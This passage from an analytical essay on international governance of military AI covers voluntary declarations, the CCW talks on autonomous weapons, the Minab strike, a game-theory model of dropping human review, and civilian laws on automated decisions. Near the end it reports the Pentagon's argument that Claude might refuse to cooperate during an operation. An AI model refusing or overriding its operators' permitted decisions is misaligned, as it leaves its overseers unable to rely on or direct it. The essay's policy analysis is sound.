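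These accounts are compatible. The software could have worked as designed, relied on the database entry and ranked the site as a naval target. An officer who checked its proposal against the same database would have found no discrepancy. She would have needed a separate source, such as a recent photograph, to notice the playground. The later account deserves somewhat more weight because it describes the investigators' findings, but it relies on anonymous officials. It is still unclear from public reports whether Maven proposed the school at all.

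### Could an outsider tell?

The table compares the Declaration's most relevant measures with what the published accounts of the war contain.

| Measure | What an outsider would need to see | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| B: legal reviews | The lawyers' review of Maven itself | A press report that the software drafts justifications for individual strikes |
| C: senior oversight | Who approved Maven for this use, and on what evidence | Senior officials' praise for the system |
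| E and G: appropriate care and training | Training records, time per target and how often officers rejected a proposal | Cooper's statement that humans decide |
| F: auditable methods and data | Any audit of the target database before the war | Leaks about the analyst's note |
| H and I: defined uses and testing | Test results for ranking targets at wartime speed | A Pentagon figure of roughly 60 per cent accuracy in recognising objects, which Military Times reports |

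An outsider cannot tell from this whether the United States followed any of these measures. But the leaks suggest a failure under measure F, because an audit of data sources might have found that analysts' notes were not reaching the people who chose targets. Kahn's supporters could fairly cite Minab as evidence that such practices matter, since a serious audit might have saved the school and a ban on autonomous weapons would not have.

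But the Declaration gave nobody outside the Pentagon a way to demand that audit or find out whether it had taken place. Even members of Congress have struggled to get answers. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a human had verified it. The investigators' findings reached Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that lawmakers were still demanding their release in July. In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until at least after the November elections, and both chambers of Congress were considering provisions that would force its release.

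The CIGI study takes a more hopeful view of verification. It suggests that governments could combine technical methods with confidence-building measures, and that outsiders could use open sources. The Minab case supports only part of this. Satellite images and a school website were enough to show that the target was wrong, but not how long an officer had looked at it or what information the software had given her.

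### If endorsing is free

Some critics think that governments endorse these texts because they give up nothing by doing so. The CIGI study calls this "norm signalling", meaning that a state makes a show of supporting a norm to improve its reputation or gain a seat in the discussion, but does not change its behaviour. The American record in Iran fits that description well, although secrecy makes it impossible to be sure.

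Supporters can reply that governments do not behave as if endorsement had no consequences, since fifty delegations left A Coruña without endorsing a voluntary text. If a ministry endorses audit trails, its parliament and its own lawyers can quote that commitment. This reply works better for the Pathways to Action than for the Declaration. Kahn explains that the Declaration's measures spread quickly because everyone would agree to them, but in doing so she concedes that most governments had little to give up.

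Her better reply is that a modest first step can lead to more demanding ones. That requires someone to keep asking for more. The Netherlands, South Korea and Spain did so through REAIM, but the United States stopped in 2025.

### Norms without Washington and Beijing

The absence of China and the United States is a concern because, according to the CIGI study, powerful states have more opportunities to persuade others and smaller states often copy them. Horowitz and Kahn accept that this absence makes a broad consensus less likely. But they point out that middle powers created REAIM, and argue that these governments should carry on without worrying much about whether the two countries take part. The summits could then offer training and practical advice to countries that are buying military AI now.

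This argument is persuasive for measures that help an army whatever its rivals do. If the Netherlands tests its targeting software properly, its forces make fewer mistakes, even if China tests nothing. The same is true of training and keeping databases up to date. A country that buys its software from an American company would depend on the seller for some of the test data, but it could ask for that data in the contract.

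The argument is much weaker when a practice slows a military down. Giving the officer an hour to examine each proposed strike would protect her judgment but could also let a mobile missile launcher escape. Lincoln Daily News' *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* (2023) reported that powerful countries were reluctant to accept legal limits for fear of falling behind their rivals. A voluntary promise to slow down raises the same fear, and a middle power that made one would want some assurance that its likely opponents had made it too.

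## The case for binding law now

Governments usually get that kind of assurance from a treaty, because every party accepts the same rule and a party that breaks it has broken the law. By August 2026, 130 states had said they wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). Human Rights Watch, which helped found that campaign, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also want one.

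Supporters of binding law want it soon because armies that have bought these weapons and trained with them will be reluctant to give them up. An Amnesty International official quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) urged states to negotiate before the weapons became "entrenched in military practice". It is unclear how widely armies already use them. The campaign says armies are already deploying autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Experts cited by the news agency DPA saw no evidence yet that anyone was using fully autonomous lethal weapons, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that public information does not always show how much a person was involved in a given attack. If DPA's experts are right, that is also a reason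 to negotiate now, since armies can accept a ban most easily before they depend on the weapons.

### Each army as its own judge

Under the US Declaration and the REAIM texts, an army that gives an officer ten seconds to review a strike also decides whether that was appropriate. Stop Killer Robots (2026) made this objection at the A Coruña summit, saying that "unenforceable guidelines" were not enough and that military AI in general needed the same legal scrutiny as autonomous weapons. Under a treaty, other parties could accuse the army of breaking the law, and in some countries a court could apply the treaty directly.

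This is a real advantage, but a treaty provides for inspectors only if its parties agree to have them. The CCW, which would be the parent treaty of any new protocol on autonomous weapons, is a discouraging example. Anews reports that procedural disputes at its review conference in November 2026 kept the parties from reviewing how they had implemented the convention. A binding rule on human judgment would therefore need its own provisions on records and disclosure for outsiders to learn more about the officer's ten seconds than they know now.

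### What "responsible" takes for granted

*The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* describes the American approach as aiming to facilitate the development and use of military AI within guardrails, not to prohibit it. Critics object that a government asking how to use a system responsibly has already decided that it may use the system.

Human Rights Watch warned in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), its briefing for the June 2026 exchanges in Geneva, that the language of "responsibility" could erase obligations that states already have and obscure where they need new rules. *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026) reports that this was already happening, with governments in official settings mostly treating legally binding human rights duties as ethical considerations.

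Supporters of a treaty think some weapons can never be used responsibly. The ICRC (2026) finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking humanitarian law. The weapon would have to recognise when a soldier was surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. The ICRC also expects that such weapons, once developed, might be used in policing, where the law allows force only when it is absolutely necessary. Better sensors might reduce these risks, but the ICRC also objects on ethical grounds. Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser, said that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm was "not something that you can fix with better technology", according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026).

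The objection to the word "responsible" is weaker when applied to REAIM, because the summits' own expert commission still proposed a binding agreement on nuclear decisions. Governments left that proposal out of the Pathways to Action, and their reluctance was probably a bigger obstacle to a binding agreement than the word "responsible".

### Software that recommends targets

Stop Killer Robots originally worked only on autonomous weapons but has since added targeting and decision-support systems. At the June exchanges, the campaign and Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". They also wanted armies to disclose what part AI plays in their use of force. The moratorium would last until states had met four conditions:

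- Systems that contribute to the use of force do not rely on unreliable data or on data that someone gathered in breach of human rights.
- People keep meaningful human control over every system used in operations, and its speed and scale stay within their cognitive capacities.
- Armies do not automate life-and-death decisions in practice while a person approves them in form.
- All systems are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

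The second condition would help the officer on night duty most. It would bar her superiors from sending her more proposals than a person can think about, whereas under the Call to Action they are only asked to bear in mind that people have limited time.

Human Rights Watch's main example is Lavender, an Israeli system that flagged people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. According to an investigation by +972 Magazine, intelligence officers spent about 20 seconds on each name before a strike, and in many cases checked only that the target was male. One officer reportedly said he added nothing beyond a stamp of approval. A rule requiring human approval would not by itself have changed this, because the officers were already approving each strike.

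The briefing also makes a legal argument that needs no new treaty. Which precautions are feasible depends partly on how much time an attacker has, and Human Rights Watch argues that an army cannot create the time pressure itself and then use it as an excuse. If the officer has ten minutes because the enemy commanders are about to leave the house, that limits what she can feasibly check. But if she has ten minutes because headquarters assigned forty proposals to one person, the army could have given her longer. This reading of the law is persuasive, though a government could reply that it has to keep pace with an enemy who also uses AI, so the pressure is only partly its own choice.

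Other groups made similar demands:

- Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026) calls for a moratorium on AI in the use of force and asks companies to stop supplying it until states have agreed on rules and safeguards.
- A joint statement by Amnesty International, Access Now, Stop Killer Robots and others asks companies not to sell or service decision-support systems for targeting people. CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military* reports their warning that human review may become a formality when software produces targets too fast.
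- The Stop Killer Robots Youth Network (2026) made the same point about automation bias and time pressure.

In its submission to the UN, the ICRC insists that people must make the legal determinations about an attack, but it does not say that commanders should avoid decision-support tools. The officer could use the program under the ICRC's approach as long as she decided for herself whether the strike was lawful, whereas the proposed moratorium would probably require her headquarters to switch it off.

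"Probably" is needed because the phrase "the basis for" is unclear. If an analyst finds the house in a photograph and the program then ranks it above other targets, a government could say the photograph was the basis. Banning ranking as well would be clearer, but would cover more of what armies already do.

Some of Human Rights Watch's demands are close to the voluntary approach. It asks states to develop common good practices on testing, legal reviews and audits, which the Declaration's working groups had planned to do. It also presented these demands at a meeting for which the Netherlands and South Korea had secured the General Assembly's approval. States are not negotiating a treaty on decision-support systems, so the wider UN talks are currently the main place to argue for binding rules on these systems.

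### A majority without a mandate

Autonomous weapons have a treaty forum, the CCW, where supporters of binding rules have argued their case for more than a decade. In 2018, the campaign named Russia, the United States, South Korea, Israel and Australia as the main opponents of formal negotiations, according to Mercado Militar's *Potencias bloquean conversaciones formales sobre los "robots asesinos"*.

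They tried again at the CCW's review conference in December 2021. The Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren’t science fiction; a push to ban them is growing* reported that, for the first time, a majority of the 125 parties wanted curbs on the weapons. But the convention works by consensus, and Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for blocking a negotiating mandate. The conference agreed only to "consider proposals" and "elaborate" possible measures, with ten days of meetings in 2022. The parties later asked the group of governmental experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", and Guterres called for a finished treaty by 2026.

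Supporters also went to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Its First Committee has adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, and in May 2025 the Assembly held its first meeting on the subject in New York. The committee adopted the fourth resolution on 29 October 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Latest news*. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 163 states voted for it and only the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. The ICRC describes the non-binding resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument.

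### What the experts agreed in September

The expert group finished its work in the early hours of 5 September 2026. In the elements it adopted, states describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system and restrict systems that cannot comply with the law. They also affirm that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). This affirmation is stronger than anything in the Declaration or the REAIM texts, which encourage judgment or call for training people to exercise it, and it is closer to the position of Austria and Pakistan than to the American view that control and judgment are useful guidance.

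The United States joined the consensus, but it may not have changed its view of the law. The experts did not settle whether the elements would become a treaty or a voluntary text, and a government can more easily accept the word "required" in a document that may never bind it.

Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and some others also insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. Four of the changes matter here:

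- The final text no longer refers to design and development, although engineers decide at that stage whether anyone will be able to stop the weapon.
- It covers only humanitarian law, where the earlier version covered all international law. A border police force using such a weapon in peacetime would fall outside it.
- It omits ethical considerations, the part of the ICRC's case that does not depend on how well the technology works.
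- It no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. An investigator would need traceability to work out why a weapon had chosen its target.

Supporters of a treaty also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Stop Killer Robots complained in August that states had not addressed this in the draft, and that their focus on legal compliance risked playing down the broader importance of human control. Even so, the campaign wanted states to negotiate from the text and fill the gaps during the talks. By September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties.

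A completed treaty based on the elements would not cover the software used by an officer who approves each strike. Only existing law and the voluntary texts would apply to it.

### The review conference of November 2026

Before the CCW's next review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the parties start negotiating a rule book, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign wanted the parties to finish a protocol within a year.

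Russia held up the first day, 16 November, by refusing to accept the agenda unless observers spoke only at the end of the session. No other state supported the demand. The United States proposed five years of discussion on non-binding guidelines. The delegates reached a compromise at about 4:30 a.m. on 21 November.

Under the compromise, the expert group has two years to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus and recommend its legal status, with a binding protocol as one option. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. By agreeing only to "elaborate" an instrument, governments have not accepted that the result should be law, as they would have by agreeing to negotiate a protocol.

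Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The parties have made some progress since 2021, when they agreed to elaborate only "possible measures". They now have a text and have agreed to turn it into an instrument of some kind. But this took five years, and Russia and the United States can each still block the next step.

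Reports agree that Russia led the opposition and that the United States resisted a binding commitment. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the United States had looked for a statement everyone could accept. NPR had reported beforehand that Israel would also oppose binding rules.

News reports disagree about the middle powers' positions. Antena 3 lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany as preferring a non-binding agreement. IBTimes UK, relaying NPR, puts France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. Antena 3 also says that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one, which fits poorly with its list. The positions of France and Germany are therefore uncertain.

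Supporters of a treaty have another way to start negotiations. Under Article 8 of the CCW, any party can propose a new protocol, and the Secretary-General must call a negotiating conference if a majority of the parties agree. That takes 65 parties, and 70 already say they support negotiations. Some of the 70 might still hesitate because Russia and the United States could stay out of the protocol. But those two countries could also stay out of a treaty negotiated outside the CCW, as the landmine and cluster munition treaties were.

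### Whether the voluntary texts delayed a treaty

In 2023, an official of Stop Killer Robots called the US draft Declaration "an attempt to radically undermine global effort towards establishing a new Treaty". The argument is that ministers asked about killer robots can point to a summit or a declaration, which eases the pressure for binding rules. These initiatives also leave small foreign ministries less time for the treaty talks, a serious problem if Just Security is right about how stretched they are.

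Defenders of the Declaration can reply that it leaves other forums alone, since it promises to support other efforts and the State Department denied that it was bypassing the UN. This reply addresses the Declaration's formal effect but not the complaint about attention and political pressure, which the Declaration could affect without mentioning the CCW.

American behaviour before 2023 gives the campaign's argument some support. At the 2021 review conference, the United States proposed that the parties spend two years considering a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, but few states were interested. Human Rights Watch objected at the time that voluntary measures would pave the way for widespread use of the weapons. Fourteen months later, Washington presented a voluntary text in The Hague, where it did not need consensus. This suggests that American officials preferred non-binding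 principles to a treaty, but it does not show that the Declaration changed the outcome in the CCW.

The timing suggests that it did not, because the same two powers had blocked a mandate in 2021, before either the Declaration or REAIM existed. Russia took no part in either, yet it led the opposition in 2026. The United States had stopped working on the Declaration by then and still opposed binding rules. The change of administration complicates that comparison, but the American position on a treaty had been much the same while the Declaration was active.

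Support for a treaty also grew while the voluntary processes were running. Human Rights Watch counted 40 states that wanted new law in December 2021. Stop Killer Robots (2025) counted more than 120 in May 2025, and 130 the following year. Calling for a treaty, like endorsing a declaration, commits a government to little, so these counts overstate how many governments would accept strict rules. Even so, the growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that the voluntary texts drew governments away from the treaty.

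Many governments have worked on both voluntary commitments and binding law. Austria chaired a working group under the Declaration and hosted a large conference on an autonomous weapons treaty in April 2024. Chile, Ecuador, Ghana, Morocco, Pakistan, Panama, the Philippines and Spain had all called for new law by 2021, and all endorsed REAIM's Pathways to Action in 2026. In October 2026, 163 states voted for the resolution on autonomous weapons in the First Committee, and a day later 171 voted for the one on military AI. At least 141 of the UN's 193 members must therefore have voted for both.

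The charge is more plausible for states that were undecided or mildly opposed. In the Netherlands, the 2021 parliamentary motion for work on a treaty led instead to the first REAIM summit. South Korea, REAIM's other founder, reportedly still prefers a non-binding agreement on autonomous weapons. But it was already an opponent in 2018, so its work on REAIM may be a result of that preference rather than its cause. If South Korea argues before 2028 that the voluntary texts have made a protocol unnecessary, the campaign will have much better evidence for its charge.

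## The case for leaving limits to each state

A government can refuse international limits on military AI and still want to limit its own army's use of it. It may prefer to do this through its own orders, training and laws because it distrusts foreign diplomats and its enemies' promises. The United States and Russia both make similar arguments, though for different reasons. China is harder to place, since it supports UN talks but has declined to endorse two of the three REAIM texts.

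### What the United States objects to

In November 2025 the US delegation explained to the First Committee why it opposed resolution 80/58, which arranged the Geneva exchanges. It said the United States would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript. The delegation feared that the resolution would lead to a "global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology and over American soldiers. It called any attempt to settle the future of AI at the UN a gross violation of national sovereignty that would stifle innovation.

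This greatly exaggerates what the resolution did, but it is more reasonable as a worry about later steps. The Netherlands told the same committee that it wanted a step-by-step approach with no fixed endpoint, and a year later the sponsors asked for a "structured dialogue". A government that expects to dislike the result has some reason to vote against the first step.

The delegation said it would still welcome talks outside the UN. The American diplomat Lauren Lovelace explained this preference in February 2026, when the General Assembly approved a scientific panel on civilian AI. She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, but would support cooperation among "like-minded nations" (AP, 2026).

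The Political Declaration was this kind of cooperation. Just Security notes that the United States has not rejected REAIM in the way it has rejected a UN role, though it also did not endorse the A Coruña text. Concern for sovereignty therefore explains the American vote at the UN better than it explains why the administration let the Declaration lapse.

Military strategy probably explains more of the vote. Klare connects the vote to President Trump's call for the United States to win a "race" for global dominance in AI. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo on speeding up the Pentagon's use of AI. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes the memo's instruction to find and eliminate "bureaucratic barriers" and its plan to use AI agents for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to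 striking it. A headquarters following this memo could see the night-duty officer's review as either a safeguard or one of those barriers.

A full defence of the American position would go further than the delegation did. Humanitarian law already binds every army, so a new rule would add little. Rivals would sign it and ignore it, and nobody could catch them. States that obeyed it would field useful systems later, lose soldiers and civilians whom better software might have saved, and look weaker to an enemy deciding whether to attack. The delegation's explanation of vote did not mention cheating or verification, but without those concerns it is hard to see why a country confident in its own standards would object to asking others to meet them.

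### Russia: human control on national terms

Russia makes the legal part of the argument in much more detail. In a working paper for the June 2026 exchanges, the Russian Federation (2026) accepted a dialogue on military AI if it was between governments and worked by consensus. It opposed a new open-ended working group, partly because the UN is short of money. It also called REAIM "destructive", saying that a narrow circle of countries was drafting standards there to impose on everyone else.

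Russia fairly objects to the word "responsible", asking who decides whether a state's use of AI is responsible, and by what criteria. The Declaration has the same problem with "appropriate". Mexico, which wants stronger language on human control, objected in November 2025 that the sponsors kept using "responsible" before states had agreed on what it meant. Russia also claims that the concept would give one group of countries complete freedom while holding back technology in "undesirable" ones. This is much less convincing, because the REAIM texts are not binding and Russia has not endorsed them.

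Russia says it supports human control but wants each state to choose what form that takes. In its 2025 submission to Guterres, Russia said that responsibility lies with the official who gives a system its mission and orders its use. That official should understand the system and decide whether to use it. An operator "or the upper-level control system" should be able to change what a weapon is doing or switch it off. The phrase "upper-level control system" is unclear and might allow another machine to supervise the weapon.

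Both documents list ways of keeping control, including familiar limits on the types of target and on the area and duration of an attack. They also list making the system more reliable, training its operators, and supervising the manufacture and disposal of its parts. Reliable software is desirable, but it doesn't give the officer the power to refuse a strike. Under the Russian approach, an army could count its factory inspections as human control and still give her only ten seconds per target.

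Russia considers it premature to discuss restrictions until states agree on basic terms, including a definition of AI. This is partly reasonable, since delegates in Geneva were still discussing what "military domain" meant. But Russia also wants the terms settled by consensus, so it could postpone the discussion indefinitely by withholding its agreement. Its conduct in the autonomous weapons talks, which it calls the optimal forum, gives reason for concern. During the November 2026 conference, Russian procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

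Russia has not insisted on consensus for every text about AI. In the same month, another committee of the General Assembly adopted a Russian draft on civilian AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, as CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports. That draft excludes military uses and calls for the protection of human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. In the military talks, Russia says it is counterproductive to bring in human rights law. It could reply that a civilian resolution does not affect its defence, but the contrast suggests that it wants a veto mainly over texts that concern its own forces.

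### China: in favour of talks, outside the later texts

China does not seem to have given a detailed public reason for declining the Blueprint or the Pathways to Action. Its diplomats have said more about the United States. At a Security Council meeting in September 2026, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that opposition to global governance of AI would serve some major powers' attempts to preserve their superiority through monopoly and digital hegemony, according to CNews. China called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety, while the American representative rejected global governance.

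Those remarks concerned AI in general, but they suggest why China might prefer the UN, where it has a vote, to summits that American allies founded. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the same two allies organised the 2023 summit whose text China endorsed. The Blueprint's passage on nuclear decisions may have deterred China in 2024, but China did not endorse the Pathways to Action, which omit that passage, either. The simplest reason may be that the later texts placed more demands on armies than the first one did.

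Analysts mostly point to military competition. Pearson argues in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* that neither China nor the United States appears willing to give up a technological advantage for the sake of caution. Hiebert describes China's position on autonomous weapons as strategically ambiguous, with intermittent support for some kind of ban. Just Security reports that China publicly favours a binding instrument on these weapons, but expects it to be wary of moving quickly on anything that would constrain its forces.

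Chinese purchasing supports this reading. Hiebert cites researchers at Georgetown University who analysed thousands of procurement requests the Chinese military issued since 2022. They found prototypes for piloting uncrewed combat vehicles and for identifying and striking targets on land, at sea and in space. The researchers suggest that one motive is political distrust of the officer corps, after purges that removed more than half of the top officers. If the researchers are right, Chinese leaders want to rely less on their officers and may therefore value an officer's review less than other governments do.

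China's position also differs from Russia's. China voted for resolution 80/58 and supported a new UN process, while Russia voted against the resolution and opposed a working group. Russia had announced that the two countries' approaches were close after their governments discussed military AI in Beijing in early 2024, according to the South China Morning Post's *Russia and China compare notes on ‘military use of artificial intelligence’*.

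### Whether existing law is enough

Whether existing law is enough depends on what states think it requires. The United States and Russia reject human rights law as a basis for the talks. India voted for resolution 80/58 but abstained on the paragraphs that mention human rights law, because it accepts only humanitarian law in armed conflict. Iran said it was premature to claim that even humanitarian law fully applies to AI. A soldier using AI software to police a border in peacetime would therefore have different duties depending on which government was right.

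Russia concedes part of the problem in its working paper, which describes a clear, shared understanding of how existing law applies to military AI as a "necessary precondition" for states to meet their obligations. States could reach that understanding without a treaty, but not if each interpreted the law alone.

The argument that rivals would cheat also applies to existing law. Nobody can verify how carefully a foreign officer weighs civilian deaths before an air strike, yet the United States accepts that the officer must weigh them. Humanitarian law generally binds an army even if its enemy breaks the rules. If duties that can't be verified were worthless, much of the existing law on attacks would be worthless too, including the law that is supposed to make a new rule unnecessary.

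A defender of the American position can answer that giving up speed would hurt an army more than those duties do. An army may lose little by sparing a hospital, but it may lose a battle if it takes an hour to approve each strike. This is the strongest part of the case, and it depends on what each side stands to gain.

### When a rival might drop human review

At A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister said that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma. A small model shows when they do.

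Suppose two hostile states have similar targeting software. Each can have an officer review every strike, or drop that review to act faster. Using invented numbers, say each state gets 3 points if both keep the review. A state that drops it loses 1 point through mistakes, such as attacks on its own troops or unintended clashes. If only one state drops it, that state also gains 2 points from being faster, and the other loses 2.

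| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
| **A drops review** | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

A does better by dropping review whether B keeps it (4 instead of 3) or drops it (2 instead of 1). B faces the same choice, so both drop review and get 2 points each, although both could have had 3 by keeping it. A treaty that records a promise but adds no penalty or means of detection doesn't change these numbers.

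The result changes if a mistake loses a state 3 points instead of 1. If its rival keeps review, a state now gets 3 points by keeping it too and 2 by dropping it. If its rival has dropped review, it gets 1 by keeping it and 0 by dropping it. Both states therefore keep review out of self-interest and need no treaty, which is also an argument for leaving the matter to them.

Now suppose that mistakes still lower a state's payoff by 3, but falling behind lowers it by 4, because the slower side might lose the war. If its rival drops review, a state gets −1 by keeping review and 0 by dropping it, so it prefers to drop it. If its rival keeps review, it still prefers to keep it. It is therefore stable for both states to keep review or for both to drop it, and each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. An international rule can help substantially in this case if each side has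 some evidence that the other is following it.

Repetition can also help, even with the numbers in the table. Suppose that the states face the same choice every year, and each will drop review for good if it catches the other cheating. Let *w* be the weight a state gives to next year's points compared with this year's, and *p* the chance each year that its rival detects cheating. Honest restraint is worth 3/(1 − *w*) over time. The value of cheating, *V*, is 4 points now plus what follows:

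*V* = 4 + *w*[2*p*/(1 − *w*) + (1 − *p*)*V*]

Restraint is worth at least as much as cheating when *w*(1 + *p*) ≥ 1, where *w* is the weight a state gives next year relative to this year and *p* is the yearly chance that cheating is detected. If a state weights next year at 0.9, the chance of detection has to be about 11 per cent. At 0.6 it has to be about 67 per cent, and below 0.5 even certain detection does not deter cheating. A government that fears losing a war this month cares little about next year, so an agreement that held in peacetime could collapse once fighting began. The model also leaves out false accusations, which would make restraint harder to sustain.

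Detection is therefore important, but it need not be perfect. An officer's review leaves little for a rival to see. Secure records of when she opened a file, how long she looked and how often she refused could help, though an army could falsify them and would hesitate to show them to an enemy. Russia rejects traceability as a subjective, non-legal concept and says that states have no duty to share the results of their legal reviews. Both Russia and the United States pressed for changes that removed traceability from the September 2026 text on autonomous weapons. Governments that cite the difficulty of checking compliance have thus opposed a measure that would make it easier.

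The table also groups all strikes together. Speed matters a great deal against a mobile missile launcher but very little against a fixed target such as a building. In Ukraine, AI controls many drones for the last 500 metres of an attack, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). A person could still review the drone's target before launch. States might therefore agree to keep human review for fixed targets, where they would give up little, even if they could not agree on drones or air defence.

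The claim that delay causes deaths is hard to assess in general. Russia says AI can reduce operators' errors and make strikes more accurate, but neither of its papers gives figures. Even if Russia is right, an army could have better software and still require an officer to check the software's proposals. Delay would cause deaths only where checking took longer than the situation allowed.

The points in the table also reflect only what each government cares about. The children killed in Minab were not American, and their deaths would reduce the American score only as far as the US government valued their lives or feared the consequences. Dropping review can therefore serve a state's own interest and still do more harm than the speed justifies. This is the main weakness of leaving limits to each state, because the people who suffer much of the harm from a mistake have no say in that state's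 decision.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Governments that set their own limits can also face disputes at home about who should set them. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* explains that the company asked for two exceptions, mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, for which it considered current models too unreliable. After talks failed, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws in March 2026. In August, a California judge found one designation unlawful retaliation, according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other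 by two votes to one. It found that the Pentagon could reasonably fear deaths if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, even if Anthropic had no hostile intent, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. Anthropic has challenged that ruling, but the designation still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). By then the Pentagon had long since agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems. There is a good argument that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how its army fights. But a standard of "all lawful uses" rules out only what the law prohibits, and the United States does not accept that the law already requires human control over weapons.

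## Whether the texts limit what may be delegated to AI

Civilian law already reserves some decisions for people. Three examples from Europe and California concern matters such as loans, face recognition and dismissals. They address the same problem the night-duty officer faces, because they require a person to do more than sign a recommendation made by software.

### Three civilian limits

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A typical case is a bank that lets software refuse a loan. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a commentary by the lawyer Thomas Helbing, describes the article as a prohibition in principle. Exceptions apply, for example when the customer has explicitly consented, but even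 then she can ask for a person to review her case.

The word "solely" leaves a gap, because a bank could pay a clerk to click "confirm" on every refusal and say that a person had decided. The EU's data protection authorities address this in their guidelines by requiring the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. On that reasoning, a software recommendation may also count as an automated decision.

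The EU's AI Act, as worded in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse their output, and stop them. A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as a camera network that picks a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people "with the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. But the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya includes an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law considers the second check disproportionate. Police and border agencies are the most obvious users of such cameras, so the exception could remove much of the rule's effect.

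California's example is SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies on one "primarily" must have a person corroborate the result, using the underlying data or other evidence such as personnel files or interviews with witnesses. The employer can't use a result that the reviewer can't corroborate. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* is slightly too broad in saying that the new laws ban employers from relying on AI to decide to fire someone. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) explains that Newsom had vetoed a wider bill in 2025 that also covered hiring, promotions and job assignments.

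Of the three, only Article 22 applies today, and has since 2018. The EU may amend the GDPR, but its Council has only agreed a negotiating position, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026). The California law takes effect on 1 July 2027. Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to uses such as biometric identification and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

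### The exclusion of defence

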